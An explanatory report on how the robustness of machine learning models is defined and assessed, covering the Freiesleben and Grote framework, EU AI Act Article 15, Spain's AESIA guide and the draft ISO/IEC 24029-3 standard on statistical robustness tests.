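# Assessing the robustness of machine learning models against their training data, model type and context of use

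## What robustness means and why it is always relative to something

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a model, or of the larger system around it, to keep a stated level of performance under stated changes. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. To build one that reads X-rays, developers collect images with doctors' diagnoses, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its output agrees with the diagnoses. A hospital can then use it on new patients. Models built this way also filter spam, score loan applications and steer cars. A model that works well can start to perform badly after a change that a person would hardly notice, such as a new scanner or different lighting in the room.

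Article 15 of the EU AI Act now requires some AI systems to be robust, but the word has no settled meaning. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) observe in *Beyond generalization* that researchers either use a narrow technical definition or leave its meaning open, and that three of the field's most influential textbooks don't list the term in their indexes.

### What a test score measures

Developers usually split one collection of examples at random into training, validation and test data. They fit the model to the training data. They use the validation data to compare candidate models and to choose settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They keep the test data aside until the end, so that the final score comes from examples that played no part in building the model. Otherwise, a model could score highly by memorising its training examples, a fault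 known as overfitting.

The score also depends on the metric. *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Adel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual ones for yes-or-no tasks. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, precision is the share of its positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly positive cases that it finds. Which one matters depends on which mistake does more harm. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that picks out videos safe for children, which needs high precision because losing some harmless videos does less damage than letting a harmful one through. A shop that watches for thieves may prefer high recall and accept false alarms.

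Because the split is random, the test data share whatever the whole collection has in common, such as the same hospitals, cameras and years. The test score therefore estimates how often the model will err on more data of the same kind, but not on data of another kind. Freiesleben and Grote cite a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Using these details also raises the test score, because the test images contain the same hooks. They also cite a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease, but could not grade many of the images from clinics in Thailand because staff had taken them in poor light.

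Test scores are still useful, because researchers often find that the models with the highest accuracy on familiar data also have the highest accuracy on changed data, a pattern called "accuracy-on-the-line". *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that averaging can produce this pattern. As Jarvis (2026) describes the work in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the team trained thousands of models on data from one setting and applied them to data from a second. An algorithm then searched the second set for examples on which the best models from the first setting went wrong. Some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75 percent of patients at another, although their average performance there stayed high. Because the algorithm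 looks for such groups, 75 percent is an extreme figure, not a typical one. But the team had excluded cases that were merely hard to classify, so difficult patients are unlikely to explain the result.

A test score helps somewhat in choosing between models, but very little in predicting how one of them will perform for a particular group of patients in a new hospital. Freiesleben and Grote say that good performance under the original conditions is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

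### Four choices

People call a coffee machine robust and leave it at that. Freiesleben and Grote argue that for a machine learning model the word needs four further entries: what must stay stable, against which changes, over what range of those changes, and within what tolerance. They also put the definition in mathematical form. Let T be the thing that must stay stable, M the thing that changes, D the set of values of M under consideration and α the tolerance. T is robust if

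d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D,

where d measures the difference between T as it is and T as it would be if somebody set M to the value m. The words "for every" make this a strict test. A single bad case inside D is enough for failure, however rarely it occurs, whereas an estimate of average risk would give a rare case little weight. A good deal therefore hangs on where an assessor draws the limits of D.

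Usually it is performance, on one of the metrics above, that must stay stable, but it can also be the individual prediction or the explanation that a system gives for a decision. Tamponi and colleagues call this the "robustness of what". A robust prediction can mean one that stays the same or one that stays correct. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines these separately because a perturbation (a change to the input or surroundings against which one tests) can alter the true answer. If someone crops a photograph until the dog is out of the frame, a model that still answers "dog" is stable but wrong. Most of the field still measures robustness by counting correct answers, but *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that using accuracy this way lacks a theoretical justification and proposes a different metric.

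Tamponi and colleagues call these changes the "robustness to what". Protection against deliberate attacks is vital for a self-driving car but may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. ISO/IEC (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, gives the example of a vague demand that a network be robust to inputs unlike those in its training data. The same network could fully meet or completely fail that demand, depending on which such inputs the tester picks.

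The range has to have limits, because every model's performance collapses under some conditions. The same ISO/IEC report defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no model can do if the phrase is read literally. The report's later pages are more practical and treat evaluation as specific to each case. An evaluation can sensibly begin with the intended domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which developers design a system. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that range, such as a cough in the middle of a dictated sentence. Out-of-domain robustness concerns conditions beyond it, such as dictation in a language the system was not built to handle.

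Finally, the tolerance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less deviation in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. In a test, the tolerance is a threshold, such as the largest loss of performance or the highest failure rate that still counts as a pass.

An invented example shows how much the choices matter. A postal depot uses a model to read handwritten postcodes from photographs of envelopes, and it reads 96 percent of the test photographs correctly. The conveyor belt shakes, so the manager wants to know whether the model is robust to blur. The top row of the table gives one version of this question. Each of the other rows alters one choice, except that a different kind of change also needs its own range.

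| What must stay stable | Change | Range | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of postcodes read correctly | Blur | Slight | Loss of 5 percentage points | 96% falls to 94% | Pass |
| Each single reading | Blur | Slight | 5% of readings differ | 5.5% differ | Fail |
| Share of postcodes read correctly | Unfamiliar handwriting | Letters from a neighbouring country | Loss of 5 percentage points | 96% falls to 83% | Fail |
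| Share of postcodes read correctly | Blur | Slight to heavy | Loss of 5 percentage points | 96% falls to 88% at worst | Fail |
| Share of postcodes read correctly | Blur | Slight | Loss of 1 percentage point | 96% falls to 94% | Fail |

The top two rows describe the same photographs. Blur turned 3 percent of the readings from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy by two percentage points. Another 1.5 percent changed from one wrong postcode to another, so 5.5 percent of the readings changed in total. A supplier could truthfully report only the top row, and the manager could still end up with a model that is useless for foreign mail.

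Setting the threshold also means deciding whether it limits the error itself or the change in performance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026), an engineering paper, uses much the same form of definition, with an object, an uncertain factor, a range for that factor and a tolerance. In one of its examples, a radar's positioning error depends on where engineers install it, and the tolerance limits that error. Freiesleben and Grote limit the change in performance instead, so a poor model can count as robust. For example, a model that reads 60 percent of postcodes on clear photographs and 59 percent on blurred ones meets their standard because its performance barely drops. Freiesleben and Grote accept this, and answer that an analysis of robustness only makes sense once a model performs well enough under its original conditions.

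### Kinds of change

Random noise is disturbance with no pattern or purpose, such as crackle on the line when someone phones an automated booking service. It is the easiest change to test because an evaluator can add it to existing data.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Adel and colleagues describe a model trained to diagnose Alzheimer's disease using brain scans from people in one region of the world. Patients elsewhere may have somewhat different brains, so the model may need adjustment before doctors there can rely on it. They can find out whether it does only by using scans from their own patients, not by reworking the original scans.

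A distribution shift that develops over time after deployment is called drift. In 2020, a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of COVID-19. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated several times and both symptoms had become less common among the infected. A model that predicts infection from the symptoms of 2020 gets worse over those two years even though the model itself has not changed, and a test at release could not have measured the decline.

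An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, to make a model err. In one medical case that Freiesleben and Grote mention, alterations too faint to see led a model to classify moles as malignant tumours with high confidence. Random noise of the same strength is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in testing, because an attacker picks a small alteration that works. Secrecy does not protect a model very well either, because an attack built on one model often works on another. An attacker may therefore need only the ability to send queries. Freiesleben and Grote judge the common defences only partly successful, because each tends to work against some attacks but not others.

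In a feedback loop, the model's own output changes the data it later receives. Loan applicants who learn that frequent small transactions raise a credit score will make more of them, and the score then predicts repayment less accurately. The lender can retrain the model on the new data, but applicants adapt to the new version too. Theorists have shown that this process can settle at a point where predictions are good and behaviour stops shifting, but only under very demanding conditions.

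These kinds overlap. The loan applicants act deliberately, but the lender sees their behaviour as drift. An assessor still benefits from knowing which kind is involved, because a feedback loop hardly exists before deployment and testing against an attack requires someone to play the attacker.

### Methods of assessment and the force of rules

The 2021 ISO/IEC report groups assessment methods into three types. Statistical methods measure performance on chosen datasets and compare the result with a threshold. Formal methods prove mathematically that a property holds throughout a defined domain. Empirical methods use trials, observation and expert judgement to decide whether a system behaves acceptably in the scenarios the assessors try. ISO/IEC (2023), the second part of the same series, adds that statistical methods can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance, but proving it requires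 some form of formal analysis. Each method gives only a partial assessment, and under the 2021 report, evaluators are expected to combine them.

Whether anyone has to carry out such an assessment depends on whether it is set out in a law, a standard or non-binding guidance. The AI Act is a law, and it obliges the providers of high-risk AI systems, roughly the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, to demonstrate compliance before the systems reach the European market. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. It is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because Article 40 of the Act presumes that those that do so comply with the requirements it covers. An international standard from ISO and IEC is also voluntary and carries no such presumption, although a contract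 or a regulator can make it obligatory. The only reason to follow non-binding guidance is that it is useful. Examples include the report by Adel and colleagues, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, and the voluntary framework for managing AI risks from the US standards agency NIST.

CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023), the European edition of the 2021 ISO/IEC report, is a technical report that offers background on existing methods. Its adoption by the European standards bodies does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. Even specialists confuse such reports with harmonised standards, as Tamponi and colleagues do with this one.

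All four choices vary with circumstances, which Tamponi and colleagues group under the use of a system, its data and its type of model. They propose European standards that take account of each. This variation makes it difficult to use a single assessment for all systems, although one would let buyers compare products and let providers know in advance what to show. The cases in the following sections test how far one common assessment can serve different models and uses.

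## The EU AI Act and the robustness failures that general AI rules name

Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies the same robustness duty to very different high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists examples of high-risk uses that include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on loans or assists in robotic surgery. Article 15 names several kinds of failure but gives no figure that a system has to reach.

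### Article 15 and Recital 75

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the official text, which has five paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with measurement institutes and others. It does not require the Commission to produce any itself, and it sets no deadline.

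Paragraph 3 requires providers to declare, in the instructions for use, a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. It does not mention robustness, but Article 13 requires the same instructions to include the level of robustness that the provider has tested and that users can expect.

Most of the robustness duty is in paragraph 4. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. In a hiring tool, an error could be a mistyped date, a fault could be a crashed database, and an inconsistency could be two records that give the same applicant different job titles. Providers must take both technical and organisational measures.

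The same paragraph suggests redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans. Recitals are the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law, which guide courts in reading the articles but do not bind anyone by themselves. *Recital 75*, from the copy of the Act that the non-profit Future of Life Institute keeps online, adds "unexpected situations" to the list of failures. It also describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it meets certain anomalies or operates outside "predetermined boundaries".

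Such a mechanism has to detect that the system has crossed a boundary, which is easy if the boundary is a temperature or a language but hard if it is a type of patient who was rare in the training data. Stopping can also be unsafe. A hiring tool can pass an unusual application to a recruiter, but a surgical robot that halts halfway through a cut needs a surgeon ready to take over.

The end of paragraph 4 covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. Suppose a hiring tool ranks men too high and recruiters follow its advice. If the tool then learns from the record of who got hired, it is learning from data shaped by its own bias. The rule is narrower than the general idea of a feedback loop. It does not clearly cover loan applicants who adapt to an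 unbiased credit score, and a lender who retrains a model once a year could argue that the model does not "continue to learn".

Paragraph 5 requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks including data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data, and model poisoning, in which someone tampers with ready-made components that the developer builds on. The list also includes adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, which try to extract private information.

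Two other general documents from 2023, the international standard ISO/IEC 25059 and NIST's voluntary framework, name much the same failures. ISO/IEC 25059 lists the qualities a buyer or developer might want in an AI system and places robustness under reliability.

| Failure | AI Act | ISO/IEC 25059 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad input or broken parts | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | Invalid or biased input, external interference | Unexpected adverse events |
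| Unfamiliar conditions | Unexpected situations | Unseen data, harsh environments | Unexpected settings and unanticipated uses |
| Change over time | Inconsistent performance during the lifecycle | Not in its account of robustness | Drift, outdated training data |
| Feedback loops | Biased outputs that influence later inputs | Not in its account of robustness | Not in its account of robustness |
| Attacks | Poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks | Adversarial input | Poisoning, adversarial examples, theft of models or data |

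ISO/IEC 25059, the NIST framework and the Act set no thresholds, and they classify attacks differently. ISO/IEC 25059 puts adversarial input under robustness, the NIST framework puts it under security and resilience, and the Act puts it under cybersecurity. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) goes into more detail, classifying attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access, but it too provides a vocabulary rather than a test with a pass mark.

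### Accidents, attacks and whole systems

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act as treating failures with accidental causes under robustness (paragraph 4) and those with deliberate causes under cybersecurity (paragraph 5). For example, a CV might contain a string of meaningless characters that raises the applicant's ranking. The case falls under paragraph 4 if a faulty scanner produced the characters and under paragraph 5 if somebody planted them to manipulate the result, even though the model receives the same input.

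Machine learning researchers would call both cases robustness, and use "adversarial robustness" when there is an attacker. The split also does not fit the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which defines a cyber threat as any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt a network or information system. This includes accidents as well as attacks. An engineer and a lawyer could both use "robustness" and "cybersecurity" correctly and still disagree about which tests a provider must run.

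Treating attacks separately makes some sense because they need their own tests. But a provider that assigns robustness and security to separate teams can easily miss some attacks. The robustness team might test only damaged scans while the security team checks passwords and servers, and neither looks for short strings of text that change a ranking.

The label also affects how a provider can show compliance. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, a high-risk system that meets the act's security requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 77* states that this leaves the duties on robustness and accuracy untouched. A provider could therefore use paperwork under the Cyber Resilience Act to show compliance on planted characters, but would still have to deal with scanner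 faults under the AI Act. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements.

Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act requires AI systems to be robust, while most research tests models. A hiring system contains a model, but also the software that turns a PDF into text, the database of vacancies, the screen that shows recruiters the ranking and perhaps a rule that sends doubtful cases to a person. Even with a robust model, the system fails if the PDF software drops every second page. A system with a fragile model may still be acceptable if a reliable check catches the model's mistakes. Published robustness scores for a model are therefore relevant evidence under Article 15, but they are not enough to determine whether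 a system complies.

### What the Act leaves open

Under the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 74*, the "appropriate" level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including the context and conditions it specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. This gives the provider considerable control over which conditions count. A company that sells its hiring tool only for German-language CVs does not have to show that the tool ranks Portuguese ones well, but it would have to if its brochure promised a tool for all of Europe.

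Nolte and colleagues also point to a tension between "appropriate" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Read literally, the stricter second phrase would require a provider to keep improving the system indefinitely, because it can nearly always collect more data or add another backup. If "appropriate" governs, the provider may weigh the cost of a further measure against the harm it would prevent. For example, a hiring tool might lose three percentage points of accuracy on badly scanned CVs when its provider knows how to reduce the loss to one. Whether that tool complies could depend on which phrase governs.

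The Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle" either, as the same analysis notes. Consistent performance could mean that average accuracy stays level from year to year, that accuracy is similar for different groups of people, or that the same CV always gets the same score. Each needs a different test, and a system can pass one and fail the others. The lifecycle might begin with the first design or only with the first sale. When it ends matters more for drift, because a hospital or an employer may keep using a product for years after the provider stops selling it.

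The Act is a little stricter about the procedure for setting metrics and thresholds. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore may not run the test and then set the threshold just below the result. But the provider still chooses the threshold, so a cautious company and a careless one could follow the same procedure and set very different thresholds.

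### The Spanish guide

Harmonised standards do not exist yet, though one on accuracy and robustness is in draft, so providers have to look elsewhere for practical advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency offers some in a guide last revised in December 2025 (AESIA, 2025). It developed the guide in a pilot sandbox, where companies try out compliance with a regulator's oversight. The guide is not binding, but it is useful evidence of how an authority that will supervise the Act thinks robustness should be assessed.

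AESIA breaks robustness into five properties:

- Reliability is consistency between earlier and later estimates.
- Stability means that the output changes only in a controlled way when inputs vary within a given domain.
- Sensitivity concerns how far the output may move when an input changes. An insulin pump, for example, must keep the dose within the manufacturer's limits.
- Relevance is the influence of each input on the output, which an assessor checks to see whether the system is right for the right reasons. An X-ray model that relies on hooks at the edge of the image would fail here.
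- Reachability applies to systems that act in an environment, and concerns whether they reach the states they should and avoid the ones they shouldn't.

The assessment has six steps. The provider sets robustness objectives and picks metrics for them, plans experiments, runs them and records the results, analyses the results against the metrics, interprets the results across all the experiments and over time, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to whichever step needs correcting.

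The guide applies these steps to a system that ranks employees for promotion. The imaginary provider selects every property except reachability, and its design team sets a threshold for each. The provider cannot find a suitable formal method, so it combines statistical and empirical ones. It stores the results of each experiment with the version of the model that produced them. For the analysis, it uses AUC, which measures how well a model separates two groups, and lift, which compares the model's predictions with a random strategy. It repeats the process until the system reaches the desired robustness.

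This procedure is sensible, and an auditor could check whether a provider had followed it. The last step has a weakness, because most of the remedies that AESIA lists for a failed assessment change the assessment itself. The provider can add objectives or metrics, rethink the experiments, alter how it collects test data or correct the analysis. Any of these may be justified, but a provider that redesigns its experiments after each failure will eventually pass one by luck. The Act's rule that thresholds must be defined beforehand offers some protection if the provider keeps records of its failed attempts and an auditor reads them.

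The guide's other example is a system that helps Spanish police detect false reports of crime. The imaginary provider concludes from its risk analysis that altering a few words should not change how the system classifies a report. The worse mistake is to mark a true complaint as false, because the police may then not deal with it properly. To test the effect of small wording changes, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports and assembles a broad collection of Spanish words. It then creates new versions of each report with 5 percent of the words changed at random, and compares the system's answers for the originals and the altered versions.

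The test is concrete, and a small company could run it in an afternoon. But AESIA does not state how many answers may change before the system fails, how many versions of each report to generate, or why 5 percent is the right amount. The result also depends on how the provider counts changes. Suppose it tests one altered version each of 100 true and 100 false reports, and six answers change. That is 3 percent of the total. If all six are true complaints that the system now calls false, it is 6 percent of the true complaints, and all six changes are of the more harmful kind.

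Replacing words with random ones from a list is also a doubtful imitation of how real crime reports vary. People who report crimes misspell words, use dialect, leave things out and tell events in the wrong order. Some replacements may change a report's meaning so much that the system should respond differently. This test can find a model that reacts to single keywords, which was the concern raised in the risk analysis, but it gives little indication of how the system would handle a new type of fraud or reports from another region.

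AESIA calls this local robustness, because the altered reports stay close to real ones. Its simpler example is an image classifier that should still recognise a car after the picture is rotated by five degrees. Passing this test on one picture doesn't guarantee passing it on another. Global robustness would hold for every possible input in a specified range, and AESIA wants providers of high-risk systems to verify both. Global robustness is difficult to verify for free text, since the range of possible police reports is very hard to specify.

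The provider in the example tries to fill the gap with what the guide calls an incomplete formal method. The provider counts how often certain words occur in a control group of reports, builds a function that gives the right answer for each report, and compares the detector's predictions with the function's. The comparison can reveal odd behaviour, but it proves nothing about other reports, because the function is known to be right only for the reports the provider used to build it.

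Other parts of the guide deal with the rest of paragraph 4. The promotion system may lack information about some employees, so it lists those with less data than average for staff to check, and can produce an alternative ranking that estimates the missing values. The police system runs in several data centres so people can still file complaints if one fails. This doesn't protect against errors by the model itself, because every copy will make the same errors on the same complaints.

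AESIA's advice on systems that continue to learn goes beyond the wording of the Act. It also covers systems that a provider retrains from time to time, which brings in far more products. AESIA treats drift in police reports as a certainty. When the system gets a report wrong, officers can record whether the report was true or false, and the provider uses anonymised copies of these cases in later training. But if the system marks a true complaint as false and the police drop it, nobody may ever discover the mistake, so no correction would reach the training data.

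Of the four choices behind any claim of robustness, the guide helps most with what must stay stable. It offers a list of properties and a long annex of metrics. Many of those metrics, such as AUC, are ordinary performance measures, which are informative about robustness only if the provider compares their values before and after a change. The annex also suggests perturbations for several kinds of data, including droplets on a camera lens, vibration, blur and ultrasound. The provider still decides which perturbations to use, over what range, on how many examples and with what threshold. It must write down the minimum acceptable values and give users a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down when it cannot guarantee them. AESIA leaves those values to the provider because it considers robustness inseparable from the system's intended purpose.

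### When the duties apply

No provider has to comply with Article 15 yet. The original dates were August 2026 for most stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed both. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It leaves the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

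*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the lawmakers' reasons for the delay. Standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and so were the national authorities that have to supervise the rules. Keeping the original date would have raised the cost of compliance by more than the lawmakers thought justified. The delay is a sign of how much Article 15 depends on other documents. In 2024, a provider could tell from the phrase "appropriate level of robustness" that it had a duty, but it had no agreed way to check whether it had met that duty.

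The Act will apply to systems already on the market by the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it may go on selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. This is an awkward test for robustness because drift can make a system less accurate without any change to its design. A hiring tool from 2027 could still be on sale in 2032, much less suited to the current job market, without ever having to meet Article 15. The amendment does not specify whether retraining such a tool on new data would count as a significant change. If it does, some providers will have a reason not to retrain.

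The amendment also gives sector laws a larger role. Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. The Commission may also limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in several other kinds of product, where the sector's own law protects people at least as well. It has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

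A new annex sorts AI systems by technology, for use in approving the outside bodies that assess some of them before sale. It has separate codes for machine learning systems that process structured data, sound and other signals, text, or images and video, and another for generative AI. An assessment body must state which codes it is applying for, so it might be approved to assess software that analyses X-rays but not software that analyses the sound of a patient's cough, even though Article 15 sets the same requirement for both.

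## ISO/IEC 24029-3: a general standard for statistical robustness tests

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international documents on assessing the robustness of neural networks, models that pass numbers through many simple linked units and learn by adjusting the strength of the links. Part 1, a technical report from ISO (2021), gives an overview of the methods. Part 2, from ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which can yield a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which are the most common way to assess robustness, so it would apply to more developers than Part 2 does.

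Part 3 has not yet been published, and ISO's catalogue lists it as under development. Work began in August 2023, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO (2025) then issued a complete draft, dated 8 December 2025, for national standards bodies to review, and the vote on it closed on 28 April 2026. A draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of the members that vote, and the final draft needs the same majority in a second vote, according to ISO's August bulletin (ISO, 2026). The bulletin does not list Part 3 among the final drafts that went to a vote in July. Until a later text appears, the December 2025 draft is the best guide to what the standard will require, but its wording may change and nobody can yet claim to conform to it.

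The earlier parts already have some influence. The six steps in the Spanish supervisory agency's guide match the workflow in Part 1, and four of the guide's five properties, all but reliability, appear in Part 2 (ISO, 2023). *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes how GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices, sifted 886 published and draft standards for relevance. The two published standards it chose for close study were Parts 1 and 2.

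### From inception to retirement

In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The draft uses both across the life cycle of a network, and a hypothetical example shows what they would mean in practice. A company is building a network that classifies ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity, as normal or abnormal.

At inception, the company must document its robustness objectives and metrics. It starts with the intended domain, perhaps adults lying still on a hospital ward, and works out which perturbations could occur there. ISO recommends working from the top down by breaking the domain into parts. These might be weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car, or the patient's movements, the electrodes and nearby electrical equipment for heart traces. The company should describe the type, variability and intensity of each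 perturbation, and justify the description.

The company must also set thresholds and justify them in writing, either at inception or during design and development, when it must base them on a measurement of baseline performance. Waiting is reasonable, because a company can hardly judge how much loss of performance is tolerable before it knows how well the network performs. But waiting also lets developers see some results before they set the thresholds, so an auditor would want to know when they set each one.

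During design and development, the company must describe its data, for example by listing the normal range of each value, the expected distribution, the missing entries and the noise. It can now also work from the bottom up, starting from failures it observes. If early recordings show that nurses sometimes swap two electrodes, the company can add swapped electrodes to its list, but it must then set and justify a threshold for them too.

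During verification and validation, the company tests the network against these thresholds. It must test each perturbation separately whenever possible, and then test meaningful combinations. A network may work despite either a loose electrode or electrical interference alone but fail when both occur together. Ten perturbations can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the draft has no rule for which combinations are meaningful, so the company will have to decide.

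The company may divide the domain into regions, such as age groups, if it justifies the division and tests each region against its own threshold. Without the justification, a developer could hide a weak region by merging it with strong ones. The test data should also be independent of the training data in meaning, as far as is practical. If the training data includes a patient's trace, a second trace from the same morning would be a poor test of whether the network can handle new patients, even though it is a separate file.

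A network that has passed the robustness tests can change during deployment. For example, engineers may store its numbers with fewer digits so that it can run on a small bedside device, and the rounding can alter some of its answers. ISO recommends checking that the adapted network still meets the thresholds.

Once the product is in use, somebody must regularly collect data that represent its current use and test the network on them against the same thresholds, at a frequency that depends on the risk. These tests are a useful precaution against drift, and the fixed thresholds prevent a company from relaxing its standards as performance declines. If the network continues to learn, the company must test each update on the old and new data, because the network can get worse at an old task while learning a new one. A later re-evaluation repeats the original tests and documents how the network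 and its domain have changed. When the company retires the product, ISO recommends a final assessment to help the designers of its successor.

This is more specific than the AI Act's requirement of consistent performance. But the draft does not assign anyone the duty to collect new data. The hospital has the traces, the company has the network, and a cardiologist has to label each trace before anyone can count the errors. Without a contract that covers all three, the regular tests may never happen.

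### Inside and outside the domain

Anyone who uses these methods must document whether a test concerns in-domain or out-of-domain robustness. ISO explains the difference using the example of a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Distant voices in the background, a cheap microphone and a corrupted audio file all concern in-domain robustness, because they can occur while someone uses the product as intended. Technical terms borrowed from English are also in-domain, as they are part of German but look unlike most German words.

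Austrian German is outside the domain because some of its words and pronunciations differ. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers gives a call centre in Vienna some idea of what would happen if it bought the product anyway, without committing the company to serving those speakers. The company can choose to test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or try to cover every form of German, including those of Belgium, Luxembourg and Liechtenstein.

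Out-of-domain robustness also covers changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of data. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80 percent of speakers are men. Suppose it gets 95 percent of women's words right and 85 percent of men's. Its average accuracy falls from 90 percent with equal numbers to 87 percent in the new setting, although it performs the same for each speaker. The company could have predicted this fall from a test with equal numbers if it had reported the results for men and women separately.

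The draft classifies distribution shift inconsistently. Its general account places differently distributed data outside the domain, but it describes distribution shift under the heading of in-domain robustness. Two testers could therefore label the same experiment differently. This is a problem because the standard's main contribution is a common procedure, but the committee could easily fix it.

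The company defines the domain itself, as it does the intended purpose under the AI Act. If it specifies "German speech in quiet rooms", poor results in a noisy café do not count against its claim of in-domain robustness. Buyers therefore need to read the domain description before they look at any score.

A system can also be robust because people step in. If a recogniser detects Swiss German and transfers the caller to a human operator, testers can measure how reliably it detects the dialect instead of how well it transcribes what the caller says. They would count the Swiss callers it fails to transfer and the German callers it transfers needlessly.

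### Ways to measure robustness

The most direct measure is the performance drop, which is the difference between a system's results on the same metric under expected and unexpected conditions. The system passes if the drop is smaller than the threshold. ISO considers this measure especially useful for out-of-domain robustness, where the company may have recordings of Austrian speakers but no precise description of how their speech differs.

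When testers understand a perturbation well enough to produce it, they can use pass-or-fail tests instead. They define how the system should respond, apply the perturbation to many inputs and measure the share that fail. The draft borrows several examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. One swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors and checks whether the answer changes. Another adds a random web address to the end of a social media post, which should not change the answer either. A third adds a positive phrase to a text and checks that a mood-detection program's confidence that the text is positive does not fall by more than a set amount.

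These tests often need no correct answers, because testers only compare the system's responses before and after the change. Testers can therefore repeat them often without labelling new data, which helps once a product is in use. However, a system can pass by giving the same wrong answer both times.

Pass-or-fail tests are harder to apply to a system that acts in an environment, because its outputs affect its later inputs. A delivery robot might reach the top of a staircase after a series of turns that each looked reasonable. Testers therefore have to try whole sequences of actions, and they may miss the few that end badly. ISO recommends statistical methods for testing such systems only when the range of possible outputs is small enough and testers can run enough sequences to cover it.

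Some failures are so rare that ordinary sampling would hardly ever find them. If a network has no failures in 3,000 random trials, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The draft therefore includes methods from reliability engineering, the field that estimates how often machines break down. One of them, multi-level splitting, works in stages. Testers sample perturbed inputs, keep the tenth that bring the network closest to a wrong answer, generate new inputs near those, and repeat. If they reach failures after six stages, the estimated probability is one tenth to the sixth power, or one in a million. The system passes if the estimate is below a critical probability that the testers set beforehand.

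The estimate is only as accurate as the assumption about which perturbations are likely. A company that assumes mild interference will estimate a lower probability of failure than one that assumes strong interference, even if both use the same network. Unlike a formal proof, the method offers no guarantee, but it can find failures for engineers to study.

The draft groups together two measures of a network's uncertainty. Shannon entropy is low when a network gives nearly all its probability to one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input many times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the answers vary. This takes a lot of computing. ISO treats low values as a sign of robustness, but they are weak evidence by themselves because a network can be confidently wrong, like the one that classified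 altered pictures of moles as malignant tumours.

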